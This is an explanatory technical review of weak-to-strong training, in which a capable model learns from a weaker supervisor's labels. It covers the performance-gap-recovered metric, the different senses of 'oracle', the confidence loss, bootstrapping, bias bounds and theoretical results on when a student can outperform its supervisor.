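# Practical and idealised methods for training a strong AI model under a weak supervisor

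## What is weak-to-strong training, and what does "oracle" mean in it?

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model on answers from a less capable supervisor. In machine learning, the people who label the training data usually know the right answers or can find them, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. Researchers study weak-to-strong training because they expect to need it. Developers shape today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This method works only as long as the raters can tell good work from bad.

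Most of the field uses the set-up from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The paper gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Somebody has to judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly, but no human reviewer could do this reliably. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) repeats the example and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

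Researchers can't score an experiment on work that nobody can check. Burns and colleagues therefore used an analogous setup in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor, a large model stands in for the future system, and the researchers have the correct answers to the task.

### The set-up and its measure

Both models start out *pretrained*, meaning they have learned from a large body of text but nobody has yet fine-tuned them for the task. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. The experiment then has three steps.

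1. Researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels. It becomes the *weak supervisor*, and its predictions on a fresh set of examples are the *weak labels*. Some of them are wrong.
2. They fine-tune the large model, the *strong model*, on the weak labels. Many papers call the result the student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the same strong model on correct labels. Its score is the *ceiling*.

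Step 2 as it stands here is *weak training*. In the main alternative, *label refinement*, the untuned strong model first writes new labels after seeing weak ones, and the student trains on those. The outer two steps stay the same, so one measure serves for both. Burns and colleagues call it the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

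Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has covered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the same steps and formula, and Anthropic's researchers still used both in 2026.

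PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In an image-recognition test reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted picture, which makes PGR negative for those 11. PGR also doesn't show how wide the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was. A supervisor at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling of 80% again give 0.5, but a one-point error in measuring the student now changes PGR by 0.5, compared with 0.05 in the first example. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues give a substantial gap between the two models as one reason for choosing their pair.

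Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect in ways that probably make the results look better than they should. Future models will be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than today's large models copy the mistakes of small ones. The pretraining text also contains human solutions to many of the test tasks, so the ability to do them is easier to bring out than an ability that no human text displays.

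### Three things called an oracle

In statistics and computer science, an oracle is, loosely, a source of answers that no real method could consult, used to show what would be possible with those answers. Papers on weak-to-strong training use the word for at least three different things, sometimes within one paper.

"Oracle" often refers to a strong model trained on correct labels for hard questions, whose performance is treated as an upper bound. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls this "the upper bound or oracle", and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) has a similar "oracle upper bound". A real supervisor cannot train an oracle, because that requires correct labels for the work the supervisor cannot judge. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use correct labels for scientific purposes,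 and that there will be none for superhuman tasks. The term "upper bound" is also slightly inaccurate, because training on a limited set of correct labels may not bring out everything a model can do. Agrawal and colleagues report that some of their students match or outperform models trained with full correct data.

The second sense is a *stand-in oracle*, which means labels from a still stronger model used in place of correct ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. Small open models supplied the weak labels, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was the strong model. For the "oracle" result, GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained on GPT-4o's answers to the training questions. GPT-4o also graded the test answers against a key. A supervisor can use a stand-in oracle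 whenever a better model exists whose answers she already trusts, but then she hardly needs the weak labels. For the most capable model of its day, no better model exists. And since the stand-in makes mistakes, a student trained on its labels may score below the true ceiling.

The same paper also uses "oracle" for a statistical method, the *idealised procedure*. This method assumes that the strong model produces answers by mixing several *latent concepts*, unobserved variables such as a persona or a way of solving a problem, and that good training changes only how often the model uses each one. The procedure identifies the concepts and their weights and recombines them. Unlike the ceiling and the stand-in oracle, which use better labels from outside, it needs only weak labels and outputs from the models at hand, so a real supervisor could in principle have all its inputs. However, she lacks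 a way to carry it out. Somerstep and colleagues themselves call the procedure idealised and say it may not be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

The meaning of "gap to the oracle" depends on which oracle is used. The mathematical results in that paper concern the idealised procedure. The GSM8K comparison measures the gap to a student of GPT-4o, so it does not estimate what the idealised procedure would recover if it could be run on those problems.

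Some papers use "oracle" more loosely. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats the untuned strong model as an "oracle" for accuracy when the training is meant to change only its style. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses the word for any quantity that depends on the unknown correct answers.

### Four yardsticks

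A PGR above zero means that the student beat its supervisor. A researcher might also want to compare the student with the best of several supervisors, the untuned strong model, or the ceiling. Success on one of these four comparisons does not guarantee success on the others.

Li and Cai prove part of this for a simplified student, a linear learner whose mistakes count by their squared size. Some of the supervisor's error is of a kind that the student can reproduce, and the student inherits it (call this part $I$). The student cannot represent the remainder and filters it out ($F$). Let $A$ be the error that the same student would have with correct labels, in other words the ceiling's own error. Then

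$$\text{supervisor's error} = I + F, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + I$$

The student therefore beats its supervisor exactly when $F$ is larger than $A$, and reaches the ceiling exactly when $I$ is zero. In their example, $A$ is 2 and both supervisors have an average error of 5, made up of a 4 and a 1. If the student filters out the 4, its error is 3, which is better than its supervisor's. If it inherits the 4, its error is 6, which is worse. Under these formulas, a student can also reach the ceiling and still lose to its supervisor, as when $A = 2$, $I = 0$ and $F = 1$. The "weak" supervisor is then better than the ceiling, and experimenters avoid this case by picking pairs in which the ceiling is clearly higher.

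When there are several supervisors, the student can also be compared with the best of them. Agrawal and colleagues combine the predictions of several small models, reasoning that in practice people with different specialities would often be available. Suppose two supervisors score 60% and a third scores 76%, their combined labels are 66% correct, and a student trained on those labels scores 72%. The student is more accurate than its training labels, but using the third supervisor's answers directly would have given better results.

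The disputed comparison is the one with the untuned strong model. If the strong model in the worked case (60, 70, 80) had already scored 75% with a suitable prompt before training, PGR would still be 0.5, even though training had lowered its score by five points to 70%.

In the transfer-learning paper, Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only when the student outperforms the strong model that had no weak supervision. In their experiments, weak training could make the strong model worse. Before training, GPT-3.5 could list words that rhyme with "instruct". After fine-tuning on pirate-style answers from a small model, Falcon-7B, it replied in a pirate's voice that it would be "instructin'" the user, and gave no rhymes. Weak training also often made the strong model substantially worse at mathematics problems.

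Hase and colleagues had already addressed this concern with a metric called *supervision gap recovered*, which replaces the weak supervisor's score in PGR with the untuned strong model's. They chose this baseline because an untuned strong model could greatly outperform a trained weak one in their experiments. They designed the metric for a related problem, in which a model is trained on correct labels for easy questions and then tested on hard ones. In the case above, it gives (70 − 75)/(80 − 75), or −1, while PGR gives 0.5.

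There is still a case for the original yardstick. Burns and colleagues expected the supervisor only to bring out, for a chosen purpose, abilities that the strong model already has from pretraining. An untuned model may have an ability without using it as the supervisor wants. If people cannot get the behaviour by prompting, the realistic alternative to the student is the supervisor's own judgement, which is the baseline in PGR. Burns and colleagues tested prompting on seven language tasks. It worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models a prompt with five correctly answered examples came close to fine-tuning on many tasks. They conjecture that this overstates how well prompting will work in future, because the pretraining text had covered many of the tasks.

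Applying Somerstep and colleagues' criterion also requires specifying which score "outperform" refers to. The hope in the pirate experiment is that the student gains the persona and keeps the untuned model's factual knowledge, so its persona score should rise while its factual score stays the same.

The untuned model seems the right comparison for anyone deciding whether to train at all, and PGR cannot replace it. Wen and colleagues sensibly report both, using PGR as the measure and the untuned strong model with a highly optimised prompt as a separate baseline. All four yardsticks require correct answers to the test questions, so a supervisor who cannot check the work could not apply any of them directly.

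### Consistency and the two requirements

Experiments compare scores at one amount of data. The theory asks what happens as the data grow without limit. Call the strong model's behaviour before training the *source* and the behaviour it is meant to have afterwards the *target*. A method is *consistent* if the distance between what it produces and the target shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. If the distance settles at some value above zero, that value is the method's *irreducible error*. (Statisticians often keep this term for randomness in the outcomes themselves, which no method could remove. Here it belongs to the method, and a different method might not have it.)

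More labels can make up for a supervisor's random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over enough examples, but not for mistakes that come from a false belief, which the supervisor will keep repeating. A single PGR figure can't distinguish these cases, because a student with a PGR of 0.9 after ten thousand labels might still be approaching 1 or might have stopped improving.

In the paper on refinement, Somerstep and colleagues set two requirements for a weak-to-strong problem and its solution. First, the method must converge to the target as the numbers of weak labels and samples of the strong model's own behaviour both grow. Second, neither kind of data can be sufficient on its own.

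In the pirate task, for example, Falcon-7B was asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered, in good pirate style, John Wayne, but the correct answer is Paul Newman. Labels like this, however many are collected, provide the persona along with wrong facts. The untuned GPT-3.5 provides better facts but no persona. The target answer combines the two by naming Newman in a pirate's voice.

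The requirements adapt an earlier list from *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024), which studied simple linear classifiers. It required that the student's error go to zero, that the strong model be able to imitate the weak one perfectly (so that it could end up copying the weak model's mistakes), and that the weak model do no better than a coin toss. The third condition is about the supervisor's accuracy, and it leaves open that labels which look like guesswork might still carry enough signal to train on if there are enough of them.

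Somerstep and colleagues' second requirement rules out any problem that weak labels alone could solve. Their case against weak labels therefore rests partly on an assumption about which problems count. They still had to prove that weak training fails even when it also draws on the strong model's original behaviour.

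## How much does training directly on weak labels recover?

In the 2023 experiments that started the field, training directly on weak labels closed about half the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the ceiling on language tasks, but only about a tenth on the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues ran these experiments on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The models are old now, but researchers still start from the same methods.

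### Three kinds of task

The language tasks came from 22 public data sets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues converted every question to yes-or-no form, so a multiple-choice question became several questions about whether a given answer was right. They made yes and no equally common, so that guessing would score 50%. The supervisor trained on one half of each data set and labelled the other half with probabilities (such as "70% yes") instead of a plain yes or no.

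In the chess task, a model receives a position from a puzzle and must produce the best next move. The supervisor was trained on 50,000 solved puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. The last task was reward modelling, a step in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The correct labels for this task were the human choices that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT.

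Weak training did best on language tasks. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap, and it recovered more than 20% even for the most unequal pairs of supervisor and student. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The rise with student size is encouraging, since the worry is about students that keep getting more capable.

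In chess, the second trend reversed, and PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some large students scored lower after training on weak labels than the same model did without any fine-tuning.

Reward modelling had the worst results, with a PGR of roughly 10% that almost never passed 20%, even when the weak and strong models were similar in size. Burns and colleagues took their results as evidence that plain reinforcement learning from human feedback "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, but changed "will likely" to "may" in the 2024 conference version. They list the difference between the language and reward-modelling results among their open questions.

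They found a partial remedy in fine-tuning the student, before weak training, to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training.

A small image test avoided the overlap between the test tasks and the pretraining text. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 56.6% of the images correctly. The student trained on AlexNet's labels was built on a newer vision model that had been pretrained only on unlabelled images. It reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 41%.

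### The confidence loss

Plain weak training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's answer, including when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to keep an answer it was sure of. They changed the *loss*, the number that training pushes down, to

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the weak label. The student's own answer, $\hat f_t(x)$, is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the label it is compared with. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts.

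The two terms can be merged, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Training then works like this:

1. The student gives a probability for each question in a batch.
2. The training program sets $t$ so that exactly half of those probabilities lie above it. These round to 1 and the rest to 0, which stops the student from drifting towards one answer for everything.
3. The program blends the weak label with the rounded answer, giving $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.
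4. The student trains on the blend.

Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of yes at 30%, while the student puts it at 80%, which is above the threshold, so its answer is treated as 1. With $\alpha$ at 0, the label is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards no. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student stays with yes and becomes slightly more confident. Burns and colleagues started $\alpha$ at 0 and raised it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Presumably this lets the student learn what the task is from the weak labels before its own answers affect the training label.

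The loss raised the median PGR across the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The paper's summary compares the 80% with the "about half" that plain weak training typically recovers, which understates the improvement for this pair. The loss did slightly worse than plain weak training when the student was small, and on some data sets it made no difference or lowered the score.

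The method is also hard to use outside tasks of this kind, because step 2 relies on knowing how often each answer is correct, which is practical only when there are a few possible answers. A supervisor who wants better essays or computer programs has no obvious threshold to set.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B on 21 data sets. The students consistently did better than their supervisor. Of the several changes to training the group tried, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently. Burns and colleagues had also found that keeping only the labels the supervisor was surest of helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were. Several standard ways of restraining a model during fine-tuning didn't help them either. More recently,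 two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four of the most promising earlier methods on a pair of Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

The chess results suggested that crossing a large gap in several steps might help, since PGR was high across small gaps and low across large ones. Burns and colleagues used a series of models of increasing size, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. The smallest model labelled puzzles for the second, which trained on those labels and then labelled a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the third, and so on.

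Bootstrapping helped in chess, most of all for the largest students. Under plain weak training, accuracy levelled off as the student grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. Early tests on the language tasks showed only small gains, and there were none in reward modelling. In those two settings, a wider gap between supervisor and student had not lowered PGR, so splitting the gap into smaller steps had little benefit. Bootstrapping also has no step that removes a mistake once an intermediate model has learned it, so the mistake carries over into the next set of labels.

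### How far the student copies its supervisor

On all three tasks, students trained directly on weak labels agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a student agrees with its supervisor on 80% of questions and the supervisor is right on 70%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions.

The copying grew worse during training. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy in reward modelling often rose at first and then fell, well before it had gone through the data once. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR, compared with the end of training, by about 5 points in reward modelling and about 15 points on the language tasks. Identifying that moment requires the correct answers.

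Weak training still made the correct answers easier to read out of the student, even where its own answers followed the supervisor's. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to the model's last internal layer. The classifier scored 72% on the untuned model and 78% after weak training, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels.

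Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model has more capacity to learn them. To test whether this result depended on the mistakes being hard to copy, they made copying easy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 for plain weak training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 for the confidence loss. Much of the success on the language tasks therefore seems to come from small models making mistakes that are hard for large models to reproduce, which may not be true of human mistakes.

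Burns and colleagues expected that a student trained directly on unlimited weak labels would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Real training runs are short, so the student keeps some of its earlier behaviour. The right mix of that behaviour and the weak labels might reach the target.

### What a blend can reach

In the refinement paper, Somerstep and colleagues model weak training as a fit to two sets of data at once. One set holds the strong model's original answers $y$, which get a share $\eta$ of the weight. The other holds the weak labels $y'$, which get the remaining $1-\eta$. The answers are numbers, and mistakes count by their squared size, so the student $f$ minimises the average of

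$$\eta\,\big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + (1-\eta)\,\big(f(x)-y'\big)^2$$

Multiplying this out gives $\big(f(x) - [\eta y + (1-\eta) y']\big)^2$ plus a term that does not involve $f$, so fitting both sets of labels is the same as fitting their weighted average. As the data grow without limit, the student's answer to each question converges to $\eta$ times the strong model's original average answer plus $1-\eta$ times the supervisor's average answer. This argument assumes the student is flexible enough to represent that blend, whereas in some theories where weak training succeeds, the student cannot copy every mistake.

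Now let $b_s$ be the source bias, meaning how far the strong model's original average answer lies from the target on each question, and let $b_w$ be the same thing for the weak labels. The student ends up off target by $\eta b_s + (1-\eta) b_w$. Its irreducible error is the squared length of that quantity, in other words its square averaged over all questions:

$$\|\eta b_s + (1-\eta) b_w\|^2 = \eta^2\|b_s\|^2 + (1-\eta)^2\|b_w\|^2 + 2\eta(1-\eta)\,b_s\!\cdot b_w$$

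The product $b_s \cdot b_w$ is positive if the untuned model and the supervisor tend to be wrong in the same direction, negative if they tend to be wrong in opposite directions, and zero if their biases are perpendicular. The pirate task is roughly a perpendicular case, since the untuned model's missing persona is mostly unrelated to the supervisor's wrong facts.

If the source and weak-label biases are perpendicular, with squared lengths of 4 and 1, weak labels alone ($\eta = 0$) leave an error of 1. The best blend ($\eta = 0.2$) leaves an error of 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8, and more data cannot reduce it further. Any $\eta$ above 0.4 does worse than the weak labels alone. The best $\eta$ depends on the sizes of the two biases, which the supervisor cannot measure without correct answers.

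As $\eta$ goes from 0 to 1, the student's final answers move along a straight line from the supervisor's answers to the strong model's original ones. In the example, the target is the right-angled corner of a triangle with short sides of 2 and 1, and the line is the longest side. The squared distance from the target to the nearest point on the line is 0.8. More data locate the ends of the line more exactly, but the target is still off the line.

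Somerstep and colleagues had seen something like this trade-off in the pirate task, where they tried stand-ins for both of the 2023 improvements. They could not change the loss used to train their strong model, GPT-4o-mini, so in place of the confidence loss they gave it every training question twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with its own original answer. This is close to a blend with $\eta$ at one half. GPT-4o then marked the student's replies out of 10 for content and for style. With Llama-2-7B as the supervisor, on 100 questions from a test of truthfulness, the doubled data gave 7.92 for content and 2.38 for style, while bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 3.79 for content and 8.42 for style. The doubled data test the confidence loss imperfectly, because that loss blends in the student's current answer, which can change during training. For the same reason, the formula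 above does not strictly cover the confidence loss.

### Two printed versions of the bound

The bound that Somerstep and colleagues print in the refinement paper differs from the formula above. It reads

$$\eta\,\|b_s\|^2 + (1-\eta)^2\|b_w\|^2 + \eta(1-\eta)\,b_s\!\cdot b_w$$

The proof derives the correct blend but squares it incorrectly, dropping the square on the first $\eta$ and a factor of 2 in the last term. The missing square matters more in the example, because $\eta$ is larger than $\eta^2$ for any real blend. At $\eta = 0.2$, the printed formula gives a minimum error of 1.44, but the correct value is 0.8. The formula also wrongly implies that no blend could improve on the weak labels alone. The main conclusion still holds after the correction, because the error is above zero unless the two parts of the blend cancel exactly.

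The earlier transfer-learning paper comes closer. In it, Somerstep and colleagues describe weak training as fitting the weak labels with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the source, so the source's share is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Both squared terms have the right weights. The last term is again half of what it should be, but it can't be negative in this model, so leaving out half of it still gives a valid lower bound on the squared distance between the student's coefficients and the target's, though a looser one than necessary.

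The term can't be negative because of how that paper describes the source and the supervisor. Each latent concept is a direction perpendicular to the others, and the target uses only one of them. The source averages over all the concepts, so it has too little of the right one. The supervisor also has too little of the right one, and has nothing of the others. If $\alpha$ is the source's weight on the right concept and $c$ is the supervisor's overlap with it, the product of the biases is $(1-\alpha)(1-c)$, which is 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.8. The biases can't cancel because both models fall short in the same direction. The refinement paper drops this assumption, so it doesn't rule out cancellation.

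### When opposite biases cancel

Suppose the task is to estimate how many days building jobs will take. The untuned strong model guesses two days too many on every job, and the supervisor guesses one day too few. A blend that gives the strong model's guess a weight of $\eta = 1/3$ is off by 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 days, so weak training reaches the target.

The supervisor can't know that she is in this situation, because she can observe only that the strong model's estimates are three days longer than hers. She would observe the same gap if the strong model were four days over and she were one day over, and then the same blend would be two days too long. No number of extra weak labels would distinguish the two cases, because the labels would be identical in both. If she knew the biases, she could subtract them instead of blending.

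Exact cancellation also requires the same value of $\eta$ to work on every question. If the strong model overestimates large jobs by two days and small ones by half a day, while the supervisor underestimates both by a day, no single value of $\eta$ can correct both. Exact cancellation would therefore be a coincidence, but partial cancellation may be common and could explain some good results.

### A supervisor who is noisy but right on average

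Training directly on weak labels works much better when the supervisor's mistakes are random. In the transfer-learning paper, Somerstep and colleagues consider weak labels that equal the correct labels plus independent noise. The weak bias is then zero, and a student trained on the weak labels alone ($\eta = 0$) approaches the target as the number of labels grows.

Noise in the supervisor's labels makes training less efficient. Even correct labels vary around their average, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the supervisor adds noise with variance $\sigma'^2$. In a linear fit, the student's squared error is proportional to $(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2)/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. To train the student as well as correct labels would, the supervisor needs to provide $1 + \sigma'^2/\sigma^2$ times as many. If the noise she adds has three times the variance of correct labels, she needs four times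 as many labels, which may be expensive but is possible.

When the weak supervisor has no bias, keeping the student close to its original behaviour increases error in the long run, because the irreducible error of a blend is then $\eta^2\|b_s\|^2$. In the earlier example, the setting of 0.2 that was best against a biased supervisor would leave an error of 0.16, which training on weak labels alone would remove. How close the student should stay to its original behaviour therefore depends on which kind of mistake the supervisor makes.

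Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of label error on a set of science questions. They fitted simple linear classifiers to the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for each question. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. They then randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the supervisor's accuracy, and a student trained on these was far more accurate than its labels.

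In a third version they combined the two, adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the noise but kept the bias. Burns and colleagues warn that random errors, which a student can easily learn to ignore, are very unlike the mistakes to expect from human supervisors.

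## Why do some theories find that weak labels are enough?

Several groups have proved that a student trained directly on weak labels can beat its supervisor and, in a few idealised settings, get arbitrarily close to the target. These proofs are compatible with the bias bound, which applies to a student that can represent everything in its labels and has an unlimited number of them. Each theory in this section gives a reason why the student would not copy all of its supervisor's mistakes.

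### Mistakes the student cannot represent

The simplest reason is that some mistakes do not fit the kind of function the student can learn. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students that predict numbers, with mistakes counted by their squared size. They define the *misfit* as the trained student's average squared disagreement with the weak labels, and prove that

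$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The proof assumes that the target is among the functions the student could learn, so the ceiling's error is zero. It also assumes that these functions form a *convex* set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. The second assumption holds when developers fine-tune only the last, linear layer of a network, because a weighted average of two linear functions is linear.

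Suppose buildings of one, two and three storeys take 10, 20 and 30 days to build. The supervisor labels them 12, 19 and 32 days, so her errors are +2, −1 and +2 days and her average squared error is 3. The student can learn only straight lines, and the line that best fits her labels gives 11, 21 and 31 days. These predictions differ from the labels by 1, 2 and 1 days, an average squared misfit of 2, and from the true times by one day each, an average squared error of 1. The student loses the zigzag in the labels because a straight line can't reproduce it, but keeps a one-day overestimate because adding a day to every job still gives a straight line.

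A student that could also learn curves would fit 12, 19 and 32 exactly. Its misfit would be zero and its error would be 3, the same as the supervisor's.

The general proof treats each function as a point and the average squared disagreement between two functions as the squared distance between their points. Let $w$ be the supervisor, $s$ the student and $t$ the target.

1. Training picks $s$ as the point in the student's set that is closest to $w$.
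2. The set is convex and contains both $s$ and $t$, so it contains the whole line between them. A small step from $s$ towards $t$, covering a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way, therefore cannot bring the student closer to $w$. In symbols, $\|w-s-\varepsilon(t-s)\|^2 \ge \|w-s\|^2$.
3. Expanding this and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives $-2(w-s)\cdot(t-s)+\varepsilon\|t-s\|^2 \ge 0$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, only $(w-s)\cdot(t-s)\le 0$ remains, so the angle at $s$ is at least a right angle.
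4. The supervisor's error is $\|w-t\|^2 = \|w-s\|^2+\|s-t\|^2-2(w-s)\cdot(t-s)$. Step 3 shows that the last term cannot lower the total, so the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

A supervisor can measure the misfit without any correct answers, which gives her a minimum for how much the student has improved but doesn't tell her how much error is left. If the misfit is 2, the supervisor's error could be 2, which would make the student perfect, but it could also be 20. The student reaches the target only when the misfit equals the supervisor's entire error.

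Charikar and colleagues also cover the case where the target lies slightly outside the student's set and there are only finitely many labels. The guaranteed gain is then smaller by a term on the order of the square root of the ceiling's error, plus terms that vanish as the number of labels grows. In their experiments on artificial data and on predicting molecular properties, the gain closely matched the misfit. They suggest using misfit to choose among several supervisors, a problem that Li and Cai study further.

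Language models output probabilities and are rarely trained with squared error. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the theorem to a family of losses that covers classification with cross-entropy. When the student's set is not convex, they combine $k$ strong models in a weighted average, and the guarantee has an extra error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

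Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved a similar theorem in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* and used it to argue for a different loss. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on the order of the two. Ordinary weak training minimises the forward version, which heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to an answer when the supervisor gives it some. The reverse version heavily penalises a student for giving probability to an answer when the supervisor gives it almost none. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore commit to the supervisor's main answer and ignore answers the supervisor gives little probability. Under the two assumptions above, this student beats its supervisor by at least the disagreement between them.

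Yao and colleagues tried six pairings of GPT-2 models on each of two reward-modelling data sets, and reverse KL gave a better student than forward KL in all 12 cases. The advantage was at most about 0.2 percentage points for newer Qwen2.5 models, which were already near 95% accuracy. It was larger when the researchers deliberately swapped some of the labels. With 30% swapped, a GPT-2 Medium student scored 90% with reverse KL and 82% with forward KL. With half swapped, reverse KL did worse, at 45% against 54%, apparently because it makes the student overconfident in wrong answers.

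The same paper also proves that the student's improvement cannot exceed a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the supervisor. Training is meant to reduce that disagreement, which also lowers the limit.

### Mistakes that neighbouring examples outvote

In classification, a student can learn the right answer for a wrongly labelled example from similar examples that are labelled correctly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives each example a *neighbourhood*, such as all the fluent paraphrases of a film review. It assumes that wrongly labelled examples have plenty of correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student is *robust*, meaning that it usually gives an example and its neighbours the same answer.

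Suppose 100 reviews form 20 groups of five paraphrases, and the supervisor mislabels one review in each group. A student that must give all five reviews in a group the same answer matches the most labels by answering every group correctly. It is then 100% accurate, even though its training labels were 80% accurate. If the supervisor's 20 mistakes instead covered four whole groups, the student would learn all of them.

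The formal condition is *expansion*. For any large enough set of correctly labelled examples that the student answers correctly and robustly, the share of wrongly labelled examples with a neighbour in that set must be more than $c$ times the set's share of the correctly labelled examples. Without expansion, the student's error could be as high as the supervisor's error rate plus the student's own disagreement with the weak labels. A large $c$ shrinks the supervisor's term in that sum, so the total can fall below the supervisor's error rate. Expansion fails if the student can reproduce the weak labels exactly, so this theory, like the one based on misfit, assumes that the student cannot.

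Lang and colleagues tested the condition on IMDb film reviews with a very crude supervisor, a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained language model. They used language models to write the neighbouring paraphrases.

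| Reviews | Rule's error | Measured $c$ | Predicted limit on student's error | Student's worst error in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The theory correctly predicted which label the student would improve on and which it might not. However, the test is small, and the values of $c$ are estimates because finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable. The student also learned to classify reviews that the rule had skipped, with a worst error of 29% on the positive ones.

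### More features than labels

Wu and Sahai let the student fit every weak label exactly, including the wrong ones, and prove that its error can still go to zero. The student and supervisor are both linear classifiers with far more features than training examples. Many classifiers therefore fit the labels perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest coefficients. A single hidden direction in the data determines the correct answer, and it stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's.

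The student's score for a new question is a multiple $S$ of the true signal plus a multiple $C$ of unrelated noise. Its accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{S}{C}\right)$$

This gives 53% when $S/C$ is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10. The supervisor's ratio tends to zero, so its labels become more like coin tosses, but they keep a trace of the signal. Over many labels, these traces add up along the direction that stands out for the student. The mistakes spread thinly over a huge number of irrelevant features, so they have little effect on new questions. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*.

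If the supervisor trained on $n$ correct labels, there is a sharp threshold in the number of weak labels: as $n$ grows, the student's accuracy tends to 100% above the threshold and to the level of random guessing below it. The threshold depends on how the features of the two models are scaled. In one of the settings that Wu and Sahai plot, it is about $n^{1.1}$, which is roughly 25,000 weak labels for $n$ = 10,000, although the theorem describes only the trend as $n$ grows.

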